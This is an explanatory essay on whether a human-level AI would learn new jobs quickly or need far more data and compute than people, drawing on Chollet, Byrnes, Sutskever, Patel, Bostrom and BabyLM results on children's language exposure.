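# Would a human-level AI need much more data and compute to learn, or mainly experience?

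## What does it mean for an AI to be at human level but inexperienced?

Researchers who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how a system that could do most intellectual work about as well as a person would learn new things. Some compare it to a newly qualified doctor or engineer, who has the ability but lacks experience and gains it quickly. Others reply that a machine may reach human level by using far more data and computation than any person could, and that it would still need far more than a person to keep learning.

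The professions have long treated ability and experience as separate things. In the United Kingdom, medical graduates start with provisional registration. Under the rules in the General Medical Council's *First year of the Foundation Programme (F1)*, they must work and show certain outcomes before their medical school issues a "certificate of experience" and they can apply for full registration. This normally takes 12 months, and doctors need full registration to practise unsupervised, according to the Medical Schools Council. The American licensing exam for civil engineers assumes at least four years of work after college, according to O*NET OnLine's *Principles and Practice of Engineering*. These graduates lack what they can only learn on the job, which doesn't mean that they learn badly or should repeat their education. Whether a human-level AI would be in the same position depends on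 how it acquired its abilities and on what "human level" means.

### How a model acquires its abilities

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, or more broadly parameters. During training, an algorithm repeatedly measures the network's errors and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce them. Everything the network retains from training is stored in its parameters.

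All this takes compute, the amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is roughly one addition or multiplication. The largest training runs probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> (a hundred trillion trillion) FLOP in 2025, according to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on the legal blog Inside Privacy.

Most of a model's broad knowledge comes from pre-training, the first and most general stage of training. In this stage, a language model mostly learns to predict the next piece of text, using a very large body of writing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then narrow the model's focus. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as a collection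 of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts and receives a reward for success, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers can do this without supplying the right answer, as long as they can score the model's attempts.

Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all change a model's parameters, and developers do most of this work before anyone uses the model. A junior doctor, by contrast, learns while doing the job. The nearest equivalent in present systems is in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from material in its input without any change to its parameters. A model may write better discharge notes when its input includes a hospital's handbook and a dozen past cases, but the improvement disappears when they are removed.

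Continual learning is more demanding, because the system must learn lastingly from experience during use without losing earlier skills. It need not involve endless retraining. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that an agent might learn a general procedure for adapting and then apply it for life with fixed parameters. The line between continual and in-context learning is therefore blurred, because a system that keeps and reads a good record of its work may improve from month to month with no change to its parameters. *AhaBench* (2026), a test of whether agents turn experience into reusable insight, uses such a system as its baseline, with fixed parameters and the earlier experience placed in the input.

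### Performance and learning

The meaning of "human level" varies because people differ in education, experience and access to tools, and no one has agreed on which tasks would represent them. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) therefore calls the phrase a sociological comparison rather than a definition. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI with roughly the range of a human mind.) This matters here because a hospital consultant with twenty years' experience and a graduate in the first week of work are both human, so the phrase doesn't specify how much experience an AI should have. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the abilities that well-educated people often have as its standard, and deliberately excludes specialised know-how of economic value. A system could meet that standard while still being inexperienced at nearly every job, which would be impossible under a definition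 that requires an AI to do every job in the economy.

An AI can be at human level in its performance or in its learning. Human-level performance means doing tasks about as well as a competent person, however the ability was acquired. Human-level learning means acquiring a new skill from about as much experience as a person needs. A learner's sample efficiency is how little data or practice it needs to reach a given level of skill. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) finds the same division among published definitions of AGI. Some require that a system can perform any intellectual task that a person can, while others require that it can learn any such task from a reasonable amount of experience. The paper objects that definitions based on performance "count outputs without counting costs".

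A database exercise shows how an AI can be capable but inexperienced. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. An agent may send up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused.

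Suppose, with invented numbers, that a competent analyst who knows the database needs three queries per question, and that a new analyst gets down to three by the tenth question. Now take two AI systems. A pre-loaded system met this very database in training, so it needs three queries from the start and scores 0.8 every time. A learning system knows nothing of the database. It needs twelve queries at first, for a score of 0.2, and reaches three by the tenth question. On that question the scores are equal. To tell such cases apart, Asawa and colleagues compute what they call gain:

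gain = score with earlier experience − score of the same system without it

For the pre-loaded system the gain on the tenth question is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and for the learning system it is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The pre-loaded system has human-level performance and has shown no learning; the learning system has human-level learning and, for the first few questions, poor performance. The difference becomes visible when the database changes. Halfway through the real exercise, tables get new names and columns new formats. A system that cannot learn would stay lost from then on, while one that can would stumble and recover. (Asawa and colleagues disguised the database so that training could not have supplied its layout in advance.)

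The distinction between skill and the ability to learn seldom matters with people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have acquired the skill through a general capacity to learn, and will probably learn other things well too. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that this inference fails for machines. His example is a lookup table that stores situations with the right action for each. In a new situation, it copies the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game, though it has almost no power to generalise. Designers can also give a program skill through built-in knowledge. Chollet says that when an engineer writes a program by hand to solve one kind of puzzle, "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's".

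The comparison with the young doctor is weak here. A medical degree is evidence of an ability to learn because every student had a similar number of years to earn it. Passing the same exams doesn't show whether an AI learns quickly or slowly until someone establishes how much data and compute its training took.

### Four meanings of "quickly"

The claim that a human-level AI would learn quickly is also ambiguous. It may mean that the AI would need few examples, little compute, little calendar time, or no engineering work by other people. Chollet's measure concerns information, meaning how much a learner must know or see. He also lists efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as things one might want to measure.

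A system that learns from few examples may still need a lot of compute. Chollet published a set of puzzles along with his definition, each with a handful of worked examples. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of attempts to solve them, reports that systems of similar accuracy differ in efficiency by more than a thousandfold. By contrast, the lookup table needs hardly any compute to store an example, but it needs a vast number of examples before it is useful.

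Calendar time is a separate constraint from data and compute. Pre-training uses enormous amounts of both, but it takes only a few months to get through more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, because many chips work in parallel. In other settings, calendar time is the only obstacle. A doctor who wants to know whether a treatment prevents relapse within six months has to wait six months, even if the lesson requires only a few patients and a minute's thought.

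The need for engineering work by others is the easiest of the four to overlook. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview with the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel separates it from sample efficiency. He asks why, apart from the amount of data, a model is so much harder to teach than a person. A senior researcher mentors a junior one by talking, showing code and explaining how to think about a problem. A model tends to need a purpose-built exercise with an automatic score, and someone to check that training stays stable. Sutskever says he hears that all the companies have teams producing such exercises for reinforcement learning.

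A model might be able to learn a new job from a hundred examples, in an hour, on a few chips, but still need a team to choose the examples and set up the training run. By contrast, a program that masters a board game by playing against itself needs no help once it is running, but it may have to play millions of games first.

New doctors do well on some of these measures but not others. They learn from few examples and without anyone redesigning them, but they need a year of supervised practice, partly because their mistakes could hurt someone. An AI might learn in less time than a doctor but need more examples. Forecasters who write only of "fast learning" don't make clear which measure they mean.

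### Two proposals that start from the learner

The idea of building a learner first and letting it acquire adult abilities dates from the start of the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wanted a machine that could pass for a person in a written conversation. He guessed that it would need about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote roughly a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that sixty people working steadily at that pace might fill the storage in fifty years. He thought a faster method desirable.

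Turing's alternative was to divide the adult mind into its state at birth, its education and its other experience, then program only the state at birth and supply the rest through teaching. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, which would make it easy to program. He took the work of educating the machine, "as a first approximation, to be much the same as for the human child". In present terms, he assumed human-level learning. He gave no argument that it would be easy to achieve, and he expected experimenters to try one child machine after another, as evolution does but faster.

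Alan Turing also argued that the method of teaching limits how fast any pupil can learn. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would take a great many blows to learn it. Turing therefore wanted the teacher to be able to give the machine orders in a language as well, which would greatly reduce the number of rewards and punishments required. Reinforcement learning has the same limit now. According to Sutskever, a model may work through a very long attempt and learn relatively little from it. Turing also noted that parts of the machines of 1950 already ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. Such speed lets a machine get through its lessons sooner, but it still needs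 as many of them.

In Chollet's view, people learn fast because they start life with useful assumptions, such as that objects persist, that some things around them pursue goals, that small quantities can be compared, and that space has a certain geometry. These assumptions are priors, meaning whatever a learner assumes or knows before it sees the data in question. A fair measure of intelligence has to account for priors, and Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks.

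He makes this exact by measuring information as the length of a computer program. Let H(S) be the length of the shortest program that performs a task well enough, and H(S | L) the length still needed when the learner's initial state L comes free. The learner's priors for that task are then

P = [H(S) − H(S | L)] / H(S)

If the shortest solution takes 1,000 bits and the learner's initial state leaves 400 of them to find, P is 0.6. Experience, E, uses the same scale. It adds up, step by step, the relevant information in the training data that is still new to the learner. When a fast learner has absorbed enough after 10 steps of a course, the next 90 add nothing to its total; for a slow learner who needs all 100, all 100 count. Each task then contributes, in outline,

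skill × generalisation difficulty / (P + E)

to an average over many tasks, weighted by how much each task matters. Generalisation difficulty is the degree to which the test departs from anything that the training, or the system's developers, prepared it for. A system that gains its skill from unlimited data has a huge E and scores low, however well it performs.

No general procedure can compute these shortest lengths, so researchers rely on tests built on the idea. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such tests may measure only an aptitude for one class of puzzle. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) calls the definition inconsistent, because Chollet seeks a measure of general intelligence while granting that human cognition is general only in a limited sense. It still prefers definitions based on learning, because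 they have an obvious measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks, while definitions based on performance need an ever-growing list of benchmarks. Chollet presents his definition as a useful one among several.

For a forecaster, though, E matters more than the sum P + E. A human-level AI would come to its first job with everything it had learned in pre-training, and all of that would count as prior knowledge for the job, however much data and compute it took. If P is large, E may be small, and the AI would pick up the work as fast as a bright graduate, even though it would score lower on Chollet's formula than a person who started with less. Sutskever's picture of a superintelligent 15-year-old who must still learn each profession assumes a good learner with little knowledge. A pre-trained model might instead be a poor learner with a great deal of knowledge, and the two would look alike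 as long as the new work resembled what the model already knew.

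## Why might a human-level AI need little further training?

The case for fast learning starts from what people do when they change jobs. A physicist who joins a bank doesn't go back to school for twenty years. She spends some months finding out what bonds are and how the bank prices them, and then she is useful. An AI with the same abilities should be able to make the same move, and because it runs on computers it should be able to make it sooner. As a list of premises, the argument runs:

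1. An AI at human level can do what people can do, and people can learn new things.
2. People enter unfamiliar fields with modest practice, because they bring a general base of knowledge and skill.
3. An AI is software. It can think and read faster than a person, and its owners can copy it once it has learned something.
4. So a human-level AI that is still bad at some job mainly lacks experience, and it would soon acquire it.

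The comparison with people implies that the AI would need few examples, and its speed and ability to be copied imply that it would need little calendar time. The argument doesn't establish how much compute the learning would take, and it assumes that the AI could learn without engineers to set up the training.

### One design for every job

The fullest recent version comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose work draws on neuroscience. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he sets out three views of how an AI might come to do industrial design. Economists who see AI as a normal technology expect people to do research and development for each new use. Researchers who expect large language models to become AGI think AI systems will take over this work. Byrnes thinks neither people nor AI systems will need to do it. He argues that the world's eight billion people share basically one brain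 design, and that a person who wants to do industrial design can just work out how, as he expects a future AGI to do.

Byrnes also gives the example of robots that people control remotely. When a new robot comes out, an ordinary person can start using it and get much better within a few hours, without any research on how to adapt the human brain to it. Byrnes concludes that a future AGI could learn to use a new robot in the same way, so it wouldn't need special robotics software.

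The human brain is his evidence that such a learner is possible. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in a fairly small genome, and it had little time to evolve after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with that brain invented farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection with survival on the savannah. This is good evidence that one learning method can work in very different fields, but it doesn't show that the first AI to match people's work will use such a method.

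Byrnes doesn't expect this of language models, whose power he attributes almost entirely to imitating human writing. He notes that children who grow up without a grammatical language will create one, as with Nicaraguan Sign Language, whereas a language model trained on no grammatical text would never produce any. His claim is therefore about a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, which he calls brain-like AGI. He guesses that it could learn from scratch on about one gaming graphics chip.

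For Byrnes, AGI is about "not knowing things, yet being able to autonomously figure them out". He imagines a million sped-up copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, whose training included nothing about cryptocurrency. They might not be able to answer a question about it at first, but after a day of reading about the subject and its prerequisites and playing with the code, they would understand it better than any human expert.

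Byrnes equates the day with months or years of subjective time, so the AI in the example must learn as efficiently as a person, though not more so, and think much faster. It would think about 90 times as fast as a person if the day equals three months of thinking, and about 730 times as fast if it equals two years. A very clever person who studied cryptocurrency for two years would also know a lot about it. A system that ran at the same speed but needed a thousand times as much study would take nearly three years, and would probably run out of things to read before then.

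Ilya Sutskever takes a similar view, which he explained to Patel in November 2025 through the history of the terms "AGI" and "pre-training". People adopted "AGI" in reaction to "narrow AI", such as chess programs that could do nothing else. Pre-training then made models better at nearly everything. He thinks the two ideas set the target too high, because they suggest a system that already has every ability. By that standard humans are not AGIs, since they lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning.

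Sutskever instead imagines producing a "superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", who doesn't know very much and sets out to become a programmer or a doctor. Putting such a system to work would involve a period of trial and error. Patel asked whether he meant a mind that can learn to do every job rather than one that already knows how to do them all, and Sutskever said yes. As a human comparison, Patel said that a new employee at Sutskever's company probably becomes productive, on balance, within six months.

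### Earlier versions

Parts of the argument are much older than language models. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that with enough hardware and the right programming, machines could learn as a child does, by interacting with adults and objects. He thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules. Part of his evidence was that one region of the cortex can take over another's work. For instance, when researchers routed signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the region that normally handles hearing, that region became sensitive to visual features. Byrnes's case for a single general learner also draws on the idea that the cortex is largely uniform.

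Bostrom also described two advantages of software. If hardware doubled in speed every 18 months, an AI would think twice as fast after 18 months even if it learned nothing new. And once one AI had mastered a field, later ones could load its weights and perform equally well without repeating the training.

Neither advantage depends on how well the AI learns. Weights are equally easy to copy whether they took an enormous amount of data to produce or very little. Copying therefore helps a slow learner as much as a fast one, but only with skills that at least one AI already has.

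*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a draft chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), contains an early version of the premise that human level includes the ability to learn. (Eliezer Yudkowsky is a writer and researcher on the risks of AI.) They thought that the AI of the time lacked generality. Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion but couldn't play checkers. Similarly, bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do what the other does. "A human, watching, can learn to do both," they wrote. They acknowledged that human intelligence may not be truly general, since people are better at some tasks than others.

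Yudkowsky's best-known argument for rapid progress is instead about self-improvement. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he notes that people gained a great deal from agriculture, science and computers but couldn't use the gains to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the brain's basic algorithms. An AI might do all of these, then use its greater ability to find further improvements. Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how much further improvement each round makes possible. He compares the process to a nuclear pile, in which the reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one other and dies out if it leads to fewer.

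In that story an AI improves by redesigning itself, while in Byrnes's it improves by learning. Byrnes says he disagrees with Yudkowsky's emphasis. He thinks that an AI good enough at research to improve itself would have that ability because of a competence that extends to every other field, so the critical step would already have happened. An AI could also have one ability without the other. One trained very heavily in programming might improve its own code but remain slow to learn anything else, and an excellent learner might find little in itself to improve.

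The argument from fast reading began with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion from an online reading group, Bostrom suggested that a human-level AI that reads very fast would learn a lot quickly if someone released it onto the internet. One participant asked why such an AI would not have read most of the internet already, on its way to human level. Another replied that weaker systems might be unable to read at all, so the first one that could would still have all the text to learn from, but conceded that this sudden jump in ability would itself need explaining.

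Language models have since borne out the objection. They are pre-trained on a vast body of public text, so a model that reaches human level will already have used up most of this advantage. It could still learn from private material, such as a company's files, and from whatever nobody has written down. A third member of the group stressed the unwritten part, arguing that reading gives theoretical knowledge but people learn most from practice, setbacks and reflection on what went wrong.

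### Patel's dilemma

AI companies spend a great deal on teaching models particular skills before release. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a chain of suppliers that builds practice environments where models learn to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel. He argues that building in these skills beforehand is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that if they won't, AGI is not near. He notes that people don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might ever use.

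Patel accepts that a human-like learner would need little special training. He argues that because AI companies do a great deal of special training, they can't have such a learner and apparently don't expect one soon. Robotics is his clearest example. People can learn to steer existing robots to do useful work with very little training, so he thinks a human-like learner would largely solve robotics. Without one, companies have to collect data in a thousand different homes on how to pick up dishes or fold laundry.

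He illustrates what is missing with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that her work had recently involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it.

Patel doesn't dispute that. He objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that the next small task will be different again, so building a separate training process for every one would never be worthwhile. Human workers are valuable because they can learn from an explanation or their own experience and then generalise, so nobody has to build such a process for them. The macrophage example concerns one of the four things that "fast learning" might save, which is engineering work by other people.

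One answer to Patel is that the companies need their laborious training only to produce an automated AI researcher. Millions of copies of it could then work out how to learn efficiently from experience. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's basic ability to learn, however many copies of it there are, would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He adds that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides, so the skills the companies choose to teach suggest that they have a different plan.

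The point about PowerPoint is fair, though a company may want to sell office software and automate research at the same time. The argument from implausibility is weaker. It depends on the assumption that only a good learner can discover a better way to learn, but a system that learns poorly might still do excellent research after training on far more mathematics and code than any person could study.

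Others answer that even if a model could learn common skills on the job, it is more efficient to train them once than to have every copy learn them again for each user. Patel accepts this for tools that everyone uses, such as browsers. But he thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company or situation, and said that AI systems had no robust and efficient way to learn that part.

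Suppose, for illustration, that good training exercises for a spreadsheet program cost $1 million, and that one copy of a human-like learner could pick up the program on the job for $100 worth of computing. Training the skill in advance would then be cheaper if more than 10,000 copies needed it. It would be a waste of money to train in advance for one laboratory's way of preparing slides, which perhaps two copies will ever need. A company that expected to have human-like learners next year would therefore still build in the common skills, so it is too strong to call that training "pointless". Heavy spending on skills that few customers need would be better evidence for Patel's suspicion.

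The dilemma also assumes that models either can or can't learn on the job. Later in the same essay, Patel says he expects this ability to arrive gradually. He predicts that companies will probably release something they call continual learning in 2026, and that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. In the meantime, models might learn a client's preferences from experience but still need special training for a new kind of machine. Training models in specific skills beforehand would make sense throughout that period, and wouldn't show that AGI was far away.

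*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), an essay that attributes much of the apparent gap between people and AI to unfair comparisons, replies to the claim that AGI can't be near if AI can't learn on the job. It points out that AI could automate jobs rapidly even if it always needed a hundred times as much data as people. Once a model has learned a skill, another copy costs only the compute to run it, which can be far less than a salary. People would keep an advantage where collecting data and training the model cost more than the wages saved, or where the work changed faster than developers could retrain the model.

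Patel believes this covers nearly all jobs. He says no fixed set of skills is enough to automate even one job, because the tasks differ from person to person and from day to day. So the disagreement is partly about how much of a working day resembles days other people have already had. Researchers could study this by observing work in offices and laboratories.

### Does the conclusion follow?

If "human level" means human-level learning, the conclusion follows almost by definition. An AI that can learn any new skill from about as much experience as a person needs can learn accountancy that way too. Critics can fairly call this argument circular, because its premise already contains everything it is supposed to establish except the claim about speed.

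Byrnes and Sutskever can accept the charge without weakening their arguments much, since both say that by AGI or superintelligence they mean something that learns. They still have to show that someone will build it. But their conclusion may not hold when a forecaster applies it to a different event, such as AI becoming able to do most office jobs. An AI could reach that level of performance through heavy training and still be a slow learner.

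In the interview with Patel, Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agree that the second will have the better career. Sutskever says that present models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate variations.

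Suppose a company trains a model in this way on every existing occupation. The model would do each one about as well as a competent person, but it would still need 10,000 hours to learn a new one.

Two commenters describe human-level AIs that learn slowly. One, responding to *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, thinks that language models will probably become AGI if developers scale them from about ten trillion parameters to a quadrillion. Without a further breakthrough, the result would be a hobbled AGI that is "slow at learning deep skills" and so doesn't quickly lead to superintelligence. The other, replying to *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that even a brain-like AI would be inefficient at first. It might need a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts, and researchers would take a while to close that gap. These are forecasts, but both scenarios are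 coherent, and either is enough to show that an AI could reach human-level performance without learning quickly.

Byrnes answers that his kind of AI would already be a good learner by the time anyone noticed it. Because it doesn't imitate people, it would have to work its way up to human understanding from nothing, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did with chess and Go. He argues that anything that would stop it from going beyond human level would already have stopped it from doing useful intellectual work. This reasoning doesn't apply to language models, which became useful by imitating people. The commenter also doubts that Byrnes's AI would learn without imitation, since developers could combine a brain-like system with imitation to get results earlier.

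Part of the argument holds under a stricter standard of performance, which requires an AI to do a job for a year and not merely pass an exam in it. Many jobs consist largely of learning. A lawyer has to master the facts of each new case, and a scientist works on questions that nobody has answered. An AI that met the standard in these jobs must be able to learn what they demand. But the standard guarantees only as much learning ability as existing jobs require, and it doesn't limit how the AI learns. A company might keep a slow-learning AI up to date by giving it the records of thousands of other offices.

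Few forecasts make clear which of these they mean. One exception is a 2016 review by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Its definition of human-level machine intelligence requires machines to match the worker at the 90th percentile of skill in each of a set of jobs, with one month of training, at any cost. This limits calendar time but not data or compute. An AI that needed a million practice cases to reach that level would qualify if it got through them in a month. It could learn quickly in any field where someone could supply that many cases, but might learn very poorly in others.

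A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after nearly two decades of learning to see, move and anticipate what others will do. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* likens the driving lessons to fine-tuning after a very long pre-training. On this view, an AI with good enough pre-training could also learn a new skill from little practice, and the usual comparison between a person and a program that starts from nothing is unfair.

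Byrnes replied that he had allowed for the teenager's earlier life. He said nobody has a general learning algorithm that could train for the equivalent of 18 years on virtual worlds, videos and books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours with minimal instruction. He argued that if one existed, someone would surely have used it, because that would have been far easier than what the makers of self-driving cars have done.

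The essay's author put the chance at about 60 per cent that a much larger version of an existing game-learning system could learn to drive as well as a human from roughly two years of varied driving, though it would be too big for a car's computer. That would be efficient learning, but it wouldn't show a general learner entering a new field, since the system would have learned only to drive. Whether an AI's broad training can do for it what childhood does for the teenager remained open between them.

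How much would the advantages of software make up for slow learning? A rough formula gives an idea:

time the AI needs = time a person needs × d / s

Here d is how many times as much experience the AI needs as a person, and s is how many times as fast it gets through that experience. Patel allows a new employee six months. An AI that is a hundred times as fast (s = 100) would need less than two days if it learns as efficiently as a person (d = 1), and five years if it needs a thousand times as much experience (d = 1,000).

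Both results assume that experience arrives as fast as the AI can absorb it, as it might in a simulator. When the AI has to wait for patients to recover or customers to reply, s is close to 1 however good its chips are. The efficient learner then takes six months, as a person would, and the slow one takes 500 years unless many copies gather experience in parallel.

### Assumptions that need evidence

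For a forecast that starts from human-level performance, the argument holds only to the extent that several further claims are true:

1. The difference in how much data people and AI systems need is small once the comparison includes what people learn in childhood and inherit from evolution, or it will shrink before AI reaches human-level performance.
2. The training that brings an AI to that level also gives it a general base, which carries over to work unlike anything in the training.
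3. The AI can turn explanations and its own mistakes into lasting skill, without engineers to build exercises for each task.
4. Learning from few examples doesn't take so much extra compute that the AI loses its advantage in speed.
5. The experience that it lacks is available at the speed of a computer, or copies can collect it in parallel and share what they learn.

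## How much data do people learn from, compared with AI models?

The data gap between people and AI models is easiest to measure for language, because researchers have estimated how many words children hear and some developers publish how much text their models train on.

### Words and tokens

Children encounter between 2 million and 7 million words a year, including speech they only overhear. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses this range to estimate a total of 24 million to 84 million words by age 12, which it rounds up to 100 million. A much higher estimate is hard to reach. In *AI Learning Efficiency*, a parent critical of the AI industry gets about 105 million words by assuming 100 words a minute, 12 hours a day, for four years, and considers both the speed and the hours absurdly high.

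Older people also read. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that a 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week has encountered up to 400 million words. A 20-year-old who grew up with little talk and no books may have encountered only 30 million.

Developers count text in tokens, the pieces a model processes, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Many companies keep their totals secret, but some makers of open models publish them. According to *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, Meta used 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, while the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3 were trained on 14.8 trillion and 36 trillion. At roughly four characters to a token, an average English word with its space is about 1.4 tokens. The table uses that rate to show how many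 times as much text a model gets as a person.

| Person | Words met | In tokens | Model trained on 15 trillion tokens | Model trained on 40 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech (Frank) | 6 million | 8.4 million | 1,800,000 times | 4,800,000 times |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot (Frank) | 60 million | 84 million | 180,000 times | 480,000 times |
| Twelve-year-old (Warstadt and colleagues) | 100 million | 140 million | 110,000 times | 290,000 times |
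| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot (Frank) | 400 million | 560 million | 27,000 times | 71,000 times |

Published ratios of AI training data to human language exposure vary widely, mainly because they use different models. Warstadt and colleagues give three or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), Frank gives three to five, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) gives five to six. Frank compared people with GPT-3, which was trained on 500 billion tokens, and Chinchilla, which was trained on a trillion. Llama 4 Scout was trained on 80 times as much text as GPT-3, while children hear about as much language as before. For a 12-year-old and a large open model, a ratio of five to five and a half orders of magnitude is about right.

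The growth of this ratio is a reason to distrust it as a measure of how well models learn. It rose 80-fold between GPT-3 and Llama 4 because developers had more text and training on it was a cheap way to get a better model, not because models became worse at learning. To find out how much text a model needs to match a child, researchers have to train one on only as many words as a child encounters and see which abilities it lacks.

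### Training on a child's share

Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words. A smaller track allows 10 million, about as many as a child encounters in the first two to five years. A little over half of the organisers' original dataset was speech, including film subtitles. Most of the rest came from books and Wikipedia.

The usual test of grammar is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "the books on the shelf are old" and "the books on the shelf is old". A model's score is the share of pairs in which it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 0.5. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared leading entries from the first three editions. The best model, GPT-BERT (2024), scores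 0.81 after training on 10 million words and 0.86 after 100 million. An individual person scores about 0.9, and the pooled judgments of 20 paid raters score 0.96.

On this test, a model trained on about as much text as a child encounters scores close to a person. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some small models also did about as well on the sentence pairs as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Models evidently don't need most of the text used to train a commercial model to learn basic grammar.

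The gap is larger on harder tests. Some constructions are so rare in everyday speech that linguists doubt whether children could learn the rules from what they hear. On a test of these, a small GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 0.65. It barely beat chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words made no difference. Children have adult-like grammar by about age five, after roughly 50 million words, according to research that Bazin and colleagues cite. The small models also do worse than both people and the large Llama on GLUE, a test of understanding that includes judging whether two questions mean the same thing. In another experiment, which won an award at the 2025 workshop, models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at detecting when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation.

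Models trained on about as much text as a person encounters cannot reliably learn from the input they are given at test time (in-context learning), and this is their most important failure for a forecast of fast learning. Charpentier and colleagues planned to save computation by giving models test questions directly, without first fine-tuning them on each task, but had to abandon the plan because 100 million words of training text were too few for reliable in-context learning. They cite earlier work in which the mechanism behind in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens. Frank notes that a child who has heard very little language can still learn the rules of a new board game at school, while models trained on a human amount of text produced, at best, incoherent continuations.

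BabyLM models also train on their text more than once. The 2026 rules, as described in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), allow a model with 100 million words of text to train on a total of a billion words, or ten passes. The organisers of earlier editions defended repetition by arguing that people remember what they have heard and can keep learning from the memory. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no evidence for this assumption, and that a child hears each sentence once. If they are right, the scores overstate how well the models learn from limited data.

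Progress on the challenge has been slow. In 2025, the best new model in the 100-million-word track averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, below the previous year's winner at 63.0. In the 2026 edition, the best English score entrants had posted on the sentence pairs by 6 May was 80.75 per cent, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). That is below GPT-BERT's result from two years earlier.

The results so far give little support to the idea that the gap exists because children get better lessons. Adults speak to children in simple sentences, respond to what they say and move on to harder things as they grow. But models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on that much Wikipedia. Entrants have often tried putting easy sentences first, with no consistent benefit. The 2025 challenge also let models learn from a larger model's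 feedback, and those that did generally performed worse than models that only read. However, only four teams tried this, and a program that scores stories is a poor substitute for a parent's responses, so interaction may still matter.

### Counting the other senses

Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch, which a word count leaves out. By the time they hear the word "zebra", they have spent years learning to tell animals from objects and one animal from another, so they only have to attach the name to a category they nearly have already. A model that trains only on text has to work out what a zebra is from the words around the word "zebra".

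The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that children receive about 1.15 million gigabytes of visual data in their first four years, assuming that 2 million nerve fibres from the eyes each carry 10 bytes per second over 16,000 waking hours. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, is 20,000 gigabytes. By this count, a four-year-old has received 57 times as much data as a language model trained on that corpus.

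*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* corrects several of these figures. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest that a fibre carries about 10 bits per second, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes also see mostly the same thing, so the second adds perhaps a fifth to what the first provides. Over roughly 200 million waking seconds up to the age of 12, that makes

10 million bits per second × 1.2 × 200 million seconds = 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits

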